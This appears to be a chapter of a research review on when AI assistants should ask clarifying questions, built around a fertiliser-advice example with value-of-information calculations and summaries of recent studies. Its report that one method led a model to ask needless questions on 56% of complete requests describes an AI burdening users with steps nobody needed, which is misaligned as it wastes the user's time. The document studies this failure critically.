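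When the assistant acts on a private fact, it may also reveal that fact to somebody else. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants memories containing signs of a health condition, a religion or money trouble, and had them reply to routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. A second model then tried to guess the private fact from the reply alone. For instance, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might request a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the person arranging the trip can probably work it out.

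Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash let the second model identify the fact in 16% to 25% of cases, after subtracting lucky guesses, although they stated it outright in less than 1%. The rates of identification are higher than for a single message because the second model had three guesses for each of five replies, and one correct guess was enough to count. The assistant could have asked the hotel whether the room had a fridge without mentioning medical supplies. Similarly, if it orders fertiliser for the farmer, it can ask the dealer for the price of half a bag without explaining that she is short of money. Before that, it can ask her how much she wants to spend, which she can answer without discussing her debts.

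## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

After the assistant has looked up what it can, some facts remain that only the farmer knows, such as whether her dealer has urea. Reading a question and typing a reply takes her time, and she may be paying for each message. The assistant should ask only if her answer is likely to improve its advice enough to justify that time and money.

A question is worth asking when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking it. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison. The *value of information* is how much the expected result improves if the assistant learns a fact before choosing what to recommend.

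### The rule and a worked example

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language models. In slightly simplified notation, the assistant should ask question *q* if VoI(*q*) > *c*, where

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b* | *y*) − *V*(*b*).

Here *y* is a possible answer to the question and *p*(*y*) is the chance of getting it. The assistant's beliefs, *b*, are the probabilities it gives to each possible version of the user's situation, and *b* | *y* are its beliefs after it hears *y*. *V* is the expected payoff of the best recommendation under a given set of beliefs, so *V*(*b*) is the expected payoff if the assistant answers now. The sum over all possible answers is the average payoff if it asks first. The burden of asking, *c*, is measured in the same units as the payoffs.

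Suppose the assistant already knows that the maize lacks nitrogen and that the farmer has manure at home. The following payoffs are invented. Urea is worth 10 if she can get it and −2 if she can't, since she then loses a day and a bus fare and the crop gets nothing. Manure is worth 6 either way. If *p* is the chance that she can get urea, the choices compare as follows, before subtracting the cost of asking:

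| Choice | She can get urea | She can't | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend urea | 10 | −2 | 12*p* − 2 |
| Recommend manure | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then recommend the better one | 10 | 6 | 6 + 4*p* |

If the two possibilities are equally likely, urea has an expected score of 4 and manure 6, so manure is the better choice without asking. Asking first raises the expected score to 8, a gain of 2. If asking lowers the score by 0.5, the assistant should still ask.

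Asking is worthwhile when *p*, the chance of getting urea, is between 12.5% and 93.75%. Without asking, the best recommendation changes from manure to urea at *p* = 2/3, where 12*p* − 2 = 6. Below 2/3, the question is worth (6 + 4*p*) − 6 = 4*p*, which exceeds 0.5 when *p* is above 0.125. Above 2/3, it is worth (6 + 4*p*) − (12*p* − 2) = 8 − 8*p*, which exceeds 0.5 when *p* is below 0.9375. Outside this range, the assistant should recommend without asking, choosing manure if *p* is lower and urea if it is higher.

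The question is worth most, about 2.67, when the chance is 2/3, because the assistant then has the least reason to prefer one choice over the other without asking. If the farmer had to walk to the dealer to find out, the effort might outweigh even that maximum value, and then asking would not be worthwhile at any probability.

The burden a question places on the user is hard to quantify. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let the user set how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and penalize only messages that exceed that limit. This seems closer to how people experience questions, though a farmer would probably find it easier to say "ask me one thing at most" than to set a word limit.

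### When a conditional recommendation does the same job

The assistant could also write, "If your shop has urea, buy it. If not, spread the manure." A farmer who knows what the shop stocks will choose correctly, so if the shop is as likely to have urea as not, this scores 8 on average, compared with 7.5 for asking first. She only has to read one extra line. If she has to go to the shop to find out and it has no urea, she still knows to use the manure when she gets home, which leaves her with 6 − 2 = 4 instead of −2. The average is then 7, still better than recommending manure blindly.

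Covering every case in one reply stops working when there are many branches. Suppose the yellowing could come from a lack of nitrogen, a lack of sulphur or too much water; the shop could have the ideal fertiliser, a substitute or nothing; and the farmer could afford a full bag, half a bag or none. A waterlogged field needs draining whatever the shop sells, but each of the two shortages has nine combinations of stock and budget, so a complete reply might need 19 branches. The farmer would have to find hers among them, perhaps on a small screen. At most three questions would identify the right branch, for a total penalty of 1.5.

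People seem to make a similar trade-off. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are, with two kinds of drink and two or four options of each kind. When participants didn't know which kind the customer would prefer, they became more likely to list everything if the menu was short, and more likely to ask if it was long. They chose among four ready-made replies about preferences, so the experiment can't show how they would handle a feasibility constraint. But it suggests that a short list of cases is a normal way to answer an incomplete request.

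Tsvilodub and colleagues explain their results by *expected regret*, the average amount a person loses by acting now instead of with full information. If a question would provide full information, its value of information equals the expected regret. An assistant that recommends manure loses 4 if the shop has urea and nothing if it doesn't, so if both cases are equally likely, its expected regret is 2.

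### How the cost of a mistake changes the answer

Some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose nitrogen can save the crop only within the next few days, and the farmer would spend those days on the trip. If the shop has no urea, she loses the harvest, and the payoff falls from −2 to, say, −50.

The assistant should then ask even when it is nearly sure that the shop has urea. At a 95% chance, the question was worth only 0.4 when the worst outcome was a wasted trip, too little to justify asking. With the harvest at risk, it is worth 2.8, and asking is worthwhile up to a chance of about 99.1%. The lower limit stays at 12.5% because, when urea is that unlikely, the assistant would recommend manure anyway, which doesn't risk the larger loss. The risk of serious harm therefore strengthens the case for asking only when the assistant would otherwise make the risky recommendation.

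People are also more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, but ambiguity in the request has a larger effect. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues told participants to carry out requests such as fetching a pot from a cabinet, and had them rate how likely they were to take various actions, including asking a question. Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. The rating rose by only about 4.5 points when a mistake would be serious, such as when the task was to break down a door with a sledgehammer.

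An assistant has less need to ask when the user can correct a mistake straight away. If the farmer is at home and knows that the shop has no urea, she can reply, "They don't sell it here," and the assistant can switch to manure. If making this correction lowers the score by 0.5, the same as answering a question, then recommending urea first scores 10 half the time and 5.5 the other half. The average is 7.75, compared with 7.5 for asking first.

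Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether assistants ask fewer questions when users can correct their answers. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean, simulate the user's replies and compare the value of asking with that of answering. They tried it with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on factual questions that had more than one possible meaning. When simulated users couldn't correct an answer, REVOIR asked about two to six questions, depending on how many words it was allowed. When users could correct it, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were about as good. None of the other methods they compared cut back in this way.

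A farmer who also assumes that the shop has urea can't correct the assistant until she gets there.

### Answers that may be wrong

So far we have assumed that the farmer's answer is correct, but her information may be a month old. Suppose her answer, yes or no, is right with probability *r*, and the chance that the shop has urea is again even. After a "yes", recommending urea scores 12*r* − 2 on average. After a "no", the assistant recommends manure and scores 6. The average is 6*r* + 2, which is 6*r* − 4 more than recommending manure without asking. If asking takes 0.5 off the score, the assistant should ask only if her answers are right more than 75% of the time. If they are right less than two-thirds of the time, it should recommend manure even after a "yes", so it gains nothing by asking.

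She may also say that she doesn't know. If the chance that she knows the answer is *k*, the question is worth 2*k*, and the assistant should ask only if *k* is above 25%. A question she probably can't answer may be worth less than an easier one about a less important fact.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include a proof of an older result, that a free answer can't lower the expected payoff, because the assistant can always keep its original recommendation. This holds only if the assistant gives the answer the right weight. Suppose the farmer's answers are right 60% of the time but the assistant treats them as certain. It will recommend urea after every "yes" and average 5.6, which is worse than the 6 it would get by recommending manure without asking.

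### Earlier methods and where their probabilities came from

Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz used this kind of reasoning long before language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message it could do nothing, ask the user whether they wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected utility of acting was

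*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, not wanted),

where *p* is the probability that the user wanted help and *u* is how good each outcome would be. LookOut scored the other two options in the same way and picked the best. As *p* rises, the best option changes from doing nothing to asking, and then from asking to acting. The limits of 12.5% and 93.75% in the maize example are thresholds of the same kind.

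LookOut got *p* from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It kept learning from whether the user opened the calendar after reading a message. Users could change the default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar to the right week. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know which fertiliser the farmer can get might tell her how much nitrogen the crop needs and let her choose the product.

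Horvitz gave asking a fixed utility and didn't work out what different questions would reveal. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, set out to rank questions by how useful their answers were likely to be. If somebody asks for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the make of their wifi card is poor if the answer is unlikely to help, and so is asking whether they have one exact version, since a "no" leaves most of the possibilities open. Their score for a question is

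Σ P(answer) × U(request with that answer added),

where U measures how much more complete the request becomes.

Neural networks estimated both quantities after training on about 77,000 requests for help from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each request came with a clarifying question that somebody had asked and the reply. For a new request, the system found ten similar ones and ranked the questions people had asked about them. In a test on 500 requests, at least one of two experts considered its top choice the best 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't use the formula and 17.5% for a random choice. When the researchers removed the question that somebody had actually asked, the neural methods no longer differed significantly. The system also didn't determine whether to ask at all, because it didn't compare the score with the value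 of answering immediately.

In *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model chooses questions by *expected information gain*, which is how much an answer is likely to reduce its uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, this is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of a "yes". In a medical test, the model proposes several questions and sorts the possible diseases into those for which the patient would say "yes" and those for which they would say "no". The researchers treat all the diseases as equally likely, so *p* is just the share on the "yes" side. With 15 diseases, a question that splits them seven to eight gains almost 1 bit, and one that singles out a single disease gains about 0.35. The method simulates up to three rounds of questions and picks the one that leads to the largest total, after an adjustment that favours even splits.

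This method worked well when the model had the full list of possibilities. Choosing among five diseases, GPT-4 diagnosed 97.0% of simulated patients correctly with the method and 91.3% with prompting alone. Without the list, it diagnosed 49.1% correctly with the method and 44.2% with prompting alone. These lower figures are probably the better guide for an assistant advising a farmer, because it has no list of everything that might stop her from following its advice. Hu and colleagues point out that real answers seldom rule out a possibility completely. For example, a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19.

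Another weakness of information gain is that it doesn't measure what the user stands to gain or lose. Suppose the farmer is equally likely to have planted any of eight maize varieties. Asking which variety the farmer planted would gain 3 bits, while asking whether the shop has urea can gain at most 1. But if the fertiliser advice is the same for every variety, knowing the variety would not improve the recommendation.

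Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured the difference by running REVOIR with information gain in place of expected payoff. With Llama-3.1-8B, the information-gain version asked 5.3 questions on average and scored 0.540 for correctness, while the original asked 1.9 and scored 0.537. Uncertainty of Thoughts may have a similar problem, as Zhang and colleagues found that it led a model to ask users questions on 56% of requests that were already complete.

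Looking several questions ahead is still useful. Suppose there is an even chance that the shop has urea and a separate even chance that the farmer can pay for it. A "yes" to either question raises the chance that she can get urea only from 25% to 50%, and manure is still the better choice at 50%, so neither question has any value on its own. Together they raise the expected payoff from 6 to 7. Asking them subtracts 0.75 on average, because the assistant needs the second answer only if the first is "yes". The methods of Dong and Nguyen-Hien consider one question at a time, so they could miss the value of asking both. The assistant could avoid the problem by asking whether she can get urea at a price she can afford.

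### Whether a model's own probabilities are good enough

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. *CATWAY* (2026), which presents a method for robots that can ask about an instruction before they act, proves that following the rule gives the lowest expected cost if the robot's probabilities are correct. Horvitz estimated the probabilities from users' behaviour, while recent methods mostly have the language model state them.

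Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate in a game of guessing animals and less so in medical diagnosis. They then combined the two tasks, giving 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.01 points per question, their method scored 8.64, slightly above the 8.30 scored by the best alternative, which they had tuned for that penalty. With a penalty of 0.20, their method scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0.

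A correct calculation would approve only questions whose expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, so on average it shouldn't do worse than never asking. Apart from bad luck, the most likely explanation for that last result is that the model overestimated how much the answers would help.

Inconsistent estimates could cause this. Dong and colleagues have the model estimate its beliefs afresh after each imagined answer, without requiring the new estimates to agree with the original ones. A model might estimate a 50% chance that the shop has urea, with the farmer equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", but then put the chance at 95% after a "yes" and 30% after a "no". The last two figures average 62.5% rather than 50%, so the estimates can't all be right, and the question will look more or less valuable than it is. A developer can check for this automatically.

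Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model score each possible intention from 0 to 10. They avoided using the probabilities it assigns to words because typos and text length can change those without changing the meaning. The rough scores were still useful in a test of household cooking tasks, where an assistant had to discover preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR, running on Llama-3.1-70B with examples from other users, satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

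Letting a model reason for longer doesn't seem to replace the calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set GPT-5.4-mini to anything above low reasoning effort, it asked very few questions. They suggest that it spent the extra effort improving its answer instead of considering whether it needed more information.

The probabilities don't always need to be precise. In the maize example, any estimate between 12.5% and 93.75% leads the assistant to ask, so estimates of 40% and 70% give the same result. Confident errors are much worse. Suppose the true chance is 60%, but the model estimates 97% and recommends urea without asking. The expected payoff is 5.2, compared with 7.9 for asking, so the farmer's expected loss is 2.7. An unnecessary question would have lowered her payoff by 0.5. Models do tend towards this kind of overconfidence, as their answers to the incomplete *QuestBench* planning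 problems showed. If a developer doesn't trust the model's estimates, it makes sense to lean towards asking when a wrong guess would do a lot of harm. A conditional recommendation is safer still when there are only two or three cases, because the assistant can write it without estimating any probabilities.

Local records could also supply better numbers than the model's estimates. A farm advisory service could count how often farmers in each district report that they couldn't find urea, and use that figure instead. It would need to update the count throughout the season.

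### How OpenAI's published rules compare

Developers' written rules mostly leave the model to judge whether a question is worth asking. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told assistants to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example was an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

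A question is valuable when a different answer would change the recommendation, and looking for actions that are sensitive to assumptions is close to checking for this. In the desktop example, the loss may also be permanent, so it is worth asking even if the assistant is fairly confident. But "as appropriate" doesn't specify how to weigh the benefit of a question against the trouble it causes, so two models could both follow the instruction and ask at very different rates.

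The wording also concerns what the user wants. The farmer's goal is clear, so an assistant that checked only its assumptions about her intent would have no reason to ask about the shop. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version was broader and included clarifying "assumptions and uncertain details", which could cover the dealer's stock. The company revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several changes, including clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

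A developer who builds a farm adviser on such a model can give it more specific instructions. For example, the developer could tell it to ask before recommending anything the farmer must travel to buy, unless the farmer has already said she can get it, and to give both options when there are only two.

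## Wording the question and using the answer

An assistant can waste a question by making it too general. If it asks the farmer, "Is there anything else I should know?", she will probably say no, because she has no reason to think that her dealer's stock matters. Asking "Which fertilisers does your shop have at the moment?" gets that information even if she doesn't realise it's important.

Doctors have a similar problem. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but an opening such as "What can I do for you today?" often draws out only one. Specific questions can bring out more. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a form that patients complete before seeing their family doctor. Its explicit questions made it easier for them to raise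 subjects such as low mood. One woman with lupus had worried that a pain in her side came from her liver, but hesitated to say so because she didn't want to seem to be telling the doctor what to think. A farmer may be just as reluctant to volunteer that she is in debt.

### Weak and strong questions about the maize

| Weak question | What can go wrong | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have any constraints? | She has to guess what counts as one | Which fertilisers does your shop have at the moment? If it has none, or you don't know, just say so. |
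| Can you get urea? | "No" could mean that the shop has none or that she can't pay for it | Does your shop have urea? If so, could you pay for a bag this week? |
| What does the problem look like? | She may only repeat that the leaves are yellow | Are the yellow leaves near the bottom of the plant or near the top? |
| What is your budget? | She may have no figure in mind, or may not want to give it | Should I plan for a full bag, half a bag or something you already have? |

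Better questions are about things the farmer can observe or choose between, and different answers lead to different advice. For instance, the position of the yellow leaves can suggest or count against a sulphur deficiency, but the assistant would still have to ask whether the field is waterlogged.

How specific a question needs to be depends on what else the assistant could recommend. If manure is the only alternative to urea, the reason she can't get urea doesn't matter, and the short question in the second row is enough. But if the shop also sells a cheaper nitrogen fertiliser, the assistant needs to know whether urea is out of stock or too expensive for her.

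The wording should also make it easy to say no. A user who is asked "You can get urea nearby, can't you?" may say yes out of politeness, then find that the shop has none. The assistant could instead ask, "Can you get urea nearby? If not, just say so." It should be equally easy to answer "I don't know", because otherwise the user may guess and the assistant may treat the guess as a fact.

A question about the dealer may puzzle someone who has just written about leaves. In *GPs asking patients to self-rate their health*, doctors asked patients whether their health was better than, worse than or about the same as that of other people their age. Several seconds of silence often followed, and some patients asked the doctor to repeat the question. Some doctors then clarified it by listing the three possible answers. An assistant can list the possible answers from the start and add a short reason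 for asking, such as "The dose depends on the product, so which fertilisers does your shop have?"

### Lessons from the reference interview

Librarians have studied this kind of questioning for decades. They call the conversation in which they work out what a visitor needs a reference interview. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on long taped interviews with librarians and information specialists, and distinguished four stages that a need passes through before it reaches the desk. For the farmer, they might be:

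1. The *visceral* need is a vague unease that she may not be able to put into words. The crop looks wrong.
2. The *conscious* need is a rambling description in her own mind. Something is harming the maize, and the family may run short of food.
3. The *formalized* need is a clear statement of the problem. Why are the leaves yellow, and how can she save the harvest?
4. The *compromised* need is the question she puts to the system, which she has shaped to fit what she thinks it can deliver. What should she apply?

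A librarian hears the compromised version of a question and tries to work back to the earlier versions. The same approach would help the farmer, because "What should I apply?" presumes that the remedy is a product, and a waterlogged field may need to be drained instead.

Taylor lists five kinds of information that librarians try to get: the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the request fits the library's files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. He considers the purpose probably the most critical, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they want it. One visitor asked only whether a certain place existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents. A deadline also affects what sort of answer is acceptable. If a client needs something within 30 minutes, that largely determines what form the answer can take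 and how many questions the librarian can ask. Much the same is true when a farmer asks for advice just before boarding a bus to the shop.

A bare "why" is an ambiguous way to ask about someone's purpose and can provoke unproductive or even hostile replies, according to *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*. The paper recommends giving the context for the question or using *neutral questions*. Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral Questioning*, describe these as a way to learn about the person's situation, the gap they face and how they expect to use the answer. An assistant might ask the farmer what happened in the field before the leaves turned yellow, what is stopping her from treating them, and what she hopes a treatment will achieve. The second question could reveal an obstacle the assistant hadn't thought of, such as a closed road.

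Le Moyne College's *Reference Interview*, a guide for library staff, recommends asking open questions, which people can't answer with yes or no, over telling visitors what their questions ought to be. This seems to conflict with naming particular fertilisers. But one of Taylor's librarians got good results by guessing. When an engineer asked about "contact terminals", the librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones until the engineer explained that he meant the wrapped type. The guesses worked because the librarian knew radio engineering. An assistant can reasonably make similar guesses about the usual causes of yellow maize, but it knows much less about one village's shop. "Which fertilisers does your shop have?" is a good compromise because it is open but still names what matters.

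Taylor offers no measurements, and his interviewees mostly served motivated specialists who had some idea of what answer they would accept. His account is best read as advice from experienced practitioners, and the developer of an assistant would need to test it with farmers.

### How well models interview a client

Models are poor at drawing out missing details when they have to choose their own questions. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven models interview simulated clients who wanted a website built. A language model played each client and revealed a missing detail only when asked about it. A client might ask for a site that searches for stocks and generates reports, but not say what the reports should contain. The 101 requests left out 632 details. Most were preferences rather than constraints, but drawing them out takes a skill similar to the one a farm adviser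 needs.

A second model acted as judge. It labelled a question *probe* if it looked for new information and *clarify* if it concerned something already mentioned. Asking the farmer which fertilisers her shop has would therefore be probing, unless she had already brought up the shop. The study uses three measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of the hidden details that the interviewer uncovers.
- *Effectiveness* is the share of questions of one type that uncover at least one hidden detail.
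- The *timing score* rewards useful questions that come early. A useful question in position *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the total is divided by the highest total possible for an interview of that length.

Suppose the farmer hasn't mentioned three relevant facts, and the assistant asks four questions, of which the first and third each uncover one. Coverage is 2/3, and half the questions were effective. The timing total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the best possible total is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so the timing score is 0.70. If the third and fourth questions had uncovered the facts instead, the timing score would have been 0.44. An assistant that asked one good question and then stopped would get a perfect timing score of 1, even though it found only a third of the facts.

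Jin and colleagues ran each model with and without written reasoning before its questions. These are the results for four of the seven:

| Model | Average turns, without / with reasoning | Coverage | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 / 5.7 | 32% / 19% | 0.35 / 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 / 5.5 | 19% / 20% | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 / 8.1 | 13% / 11% | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 / 5.9 | 8% / 7% | 0.19 / 0.28 |

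No model uncovered more than a third of the details. GPT-5.2 without reasoning nearly always used all 20 turns and still missed 87%, so asking more questions didn't solve the problem. Reasoning improved every model's timing score, but some of that gain may come from shorter interviews. DeepSeek asked about half as many questions and found far fewer details. Developers have since replaced these models, which date from around the start of 2026.

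The models asked far more probing questions than clarifying ones, and the probing questions worked better. Without reasoning, 22% to 51% of a model's probing questions uncovered something, compared with 4% to 29% of its clarifying questions. Jin and colleagues conclude that models struggle to ask precise clarifying questions. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The judge had instructions to check probing questions against the hidden details, but no such instructions for clarifying questions. Clarifying questions are also about something already mentioned, so they have less chance of uncovering anything new.

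The models also neglected whole subjects. DeepSeek, without reasoning, uncovered nearly half of the details about how the site should work and what it should contain, but only about 1% of those about its visual style. No other model did better on style, although the simulated clients would have answered questions about it. A farm adviser could similarly ask several sensible questions about the crop and none about money. Jin and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, giving models a structured map of the kinds of detail to cover. For a farm adviser, this could be a short list such as supply, money, labour, transport and timing.

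### When answers make the result worse

A model can ask reasonable questions and still misuse the replies. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this with 500 planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each puzzle, a person has told a robot only some of her goals. She might ask for block 5 to go on block 1, but also want block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip. The model sees the plan she expects the robot to follow, which contains clues to the missing goals. To succeed, it must name all her goals and no others.

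None of the models asked a question when the researchers told them only to identify the goals, which is unsurprising because the prompt called for an answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another model that knew the goals replied on the person's behalf.

The replies helped Gemma-4-26B a great deal. With otherwise identical wording, it solved 47% of the block puzzles after asking and 11% without asking. But with one version of the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B did worse on four of the five kinds of puzzle. Its score on rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%, and the share of its answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from about 11% to more than a third. These comparisons are approximate because some puzzles timed out and the completed sets differ slightly.

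The simulated person may be partly to blame, because it occasionally gave false information, such as that the robot already had the full list of goals. At other times it listed every goal, which left the model nothing to work out. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't measure how often either happened, so their results can't show whether Qwen misused good answers or trusted bad ones. A farm adviser could make both mistakes. For example, it might misuse a good answer by hearing that the shop has no urea and concluding that the farmer can't buy any fertiliser.

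Many of the models' questions compared the stated goals with the plan. One asked whether the person wanted a picture of a particular target, since the plan included calibrating for it. This question covers one thing and gives the reason for asking. The same form would suit the farmer: "You said the floods had cut the road. Has the dealer had a delivery since?" This form seems promising, but the study didn't compare the value of different kinds of question.

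### Answering while some facts are unknown

Sometimes the farmer doesn't know what the dealer has, or another question would be more trouble for her than it is worth. The assistant then has to answer without that information. It can state its assumption, make the recommendation conditional, or add a fallback that needs nothing unusual.

Stating the assumption at the start of the reply takes the fewest words, but on its own it leaves the farmer with no alternative if the shop has no urea. This approach suits assumptions that are probably true and easy to correct.

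The conditions in a conditional recommendation should be things she can see for herself. "If your soil lacks nitrogen" is no help to somebody without a soil test, while "if the lower leaves are yellow and the field isn't waterlogged" sends her to look at the plants. The cases should also follow the order in which she will meet them. At the counter she might need to know the following:

- If the shop has urea, buy it and use the dose already given.
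- If it has only another nitrogen fertiliser, send the assistant the numbers on the bag before using it, because the dose will be different.
- If it has neither, don't accept a substitute. Go home and use the fallback.

Without the last instruction, she might buy whatever the dealer happens to recommend.

A fallback should depend only on things the farmer has confirmed having or almost certainly has. Opening a channel to drain a wet field takes a tool and some labour. Spreading manure is a good fallback for a farmer who keeps animals, but useless to one who has none. The assistant should also be honest about a fallback's drawbacks. Manure usually releases its nitrogen more slowly than urea, and a farmer who thinks they are equivalent may skip a worthwhile trip to get urea.

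The three fit into one short reply: "Your maize probably needs nitrogen if the yellow leaves are near the bottom and the field isn't waterlogged. I'd phone the dealer before you travel. If he has urea, I'd buy one bag. If he doesn't, you can spread the manure you mentioned, which will help more slowly."

### When nothing meets every requirement

Occasionally the assistant learns everything it needs and finds that no option fits. Suppose the farmer wants a fertiliser that costs less than 2,000 shillings, is on sale in her village and is available this week. If no product meets all three requirements, she will have to relax at least one.

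People often make this adjustment for themselves. One of Taylor's students wanted to know how a particular amplifier worked in a computer's memory unit. When he ran out of specific information, he asked how engineers analyse such amplifiers in general. An assistant that does this for a user needs to know which requirement matters least to her. It also needs to separate requirements from facts. The farmer can decide to travel to town or wait a week, but can't change the fact that the village shop is empty.

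*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests whether a model can infer the least important requirement from a conversation. The benchmark has 122 car searches. Each specifies a make, a body style, a transmission and which wheels the engine drives, plus two or four further requirements, such as a maximum price or minimum fuel economy. No car in the catalogue meets every requirement in a search. A short description of the buyer implies how much each further requirement matters, and a model playing the buyer answers the assistant's questions. The assistant should drop the least important requirement and recommend the car that best satisfies the rest.

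Kurmaz tried three ways to estimate importance:

- *Local weighting* gives each requirement a score from 0 to 1, based only on the buyer's answer about that requirement. "I can't go above $30,000" might score 0.9 and "newer would be nice" 0.2, so the assistant would drop the age limit first.
- *Global weighting* waits until the conversation is over, reads all of it and divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements.
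- *Pairwise ranking* compares the requirements two at a time and drops the one that wins least often.

Neither baseline uses the importance of the requirements. The greedy one drops the requirement whose removal leaves the fewest cars, as long as at least one car is left. The other uses a program to check which changes would make the search succeed. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the hardest searches. These have four further requirements and only one whose removal produces any cars.

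| Method | Dropped the right requirement | Recommended the right car | Ended with no car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46.3% | 43.9% | 34.1% |
| Global weighting | 65.9% | 24.4% | 4.9% |
| Pairwise ranking | 48.8% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Greedy | 43.9% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Checking program | 14.6% | 4.9% | 0% |

The baselines always recommended a car, but usually the wrong one. Local weighting recommended the right car most often, although it gave a third of buyers no recommendation. Kurmaz eliminated these failures by switching to the greedy method whenever dropping the least important requirement didn't work.

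Some of the apparent successes were mistakes. With the greedy method, 36.6% of these searches returned cars before the assistant had dropped any requirements. That should have been impossible, so the assistant must have missed or misrecorded a requirement. A farm adviser that forgot the spending limit would also find a fertiliser easily, but the farmer would discover when paying that it was over the limit.

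Further training raised the share of correct recommendations from local weighting from 36% to 48%, averaged over all kinds of search. The test set had only about 25 searches, so the gain means three more buyers got a correct recommendation. The preferences were also artificial and never changed during a conversation.

Even after training, the assistant was wrong about half the time when it inferred what the buyer would give up. When only two or three compromises are possible, it is safer to ask: "Nothing in your village is under 2,000 shillings this week. Would you rather pay more, go to town or wait for the next delivery?" The farmer can answer in a few words, and she learns from the question why she isn't getting what she requested. Inference is more useful for ranking a long list of compromises so the assistant can offer the most likely ones first.

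### People check less after answering questions

Asking good questions can lead people to examine an assistant's advice less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people recruited online, most of whom used AI tools daily or weekly. Half got a recommendation straight away, and half answered two questions first.

Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, planning a trip to New York or arranging a group dinner. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the participant hadn't yet expressed. In one part, the participant was buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week, but they could either install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. Each question offered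 two options and mentioned a drawback of each.

The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. Each participant saw three replies: one met every requirement, and two each broke exactly one. A flawed reply about the lock respected the participant's wish to fit it themselves but included a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The list of requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by checking the reply against it. They then either used the reply unchanged or marked the parts they wanted to revise.

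| Outcome | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a flawed reply | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The differences in acceptance and reading time were statistically significant, but the difference in naming errors was not and could be due to chance. Questions raised acceptance of good and bad replies by similar amounts, which suggests that people became more accepting in general rather than worse at telling the two apart. Accepting a correct reply is a benefit, and participants who had answered questions made fewer requests for changes based on their preferences. They also felt better understood and more satisfied with the assistant, and reported less need to double-check, but their ratings of trust in it hardly differed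 from the other group's.

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of flawed replies unchanged when the error was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They named the error in 23% of the first set of cases and 37% of the second. Both differences were significant. People who had answered no questions accepted 39%, which is close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance came from the parts the assistant had asked about.

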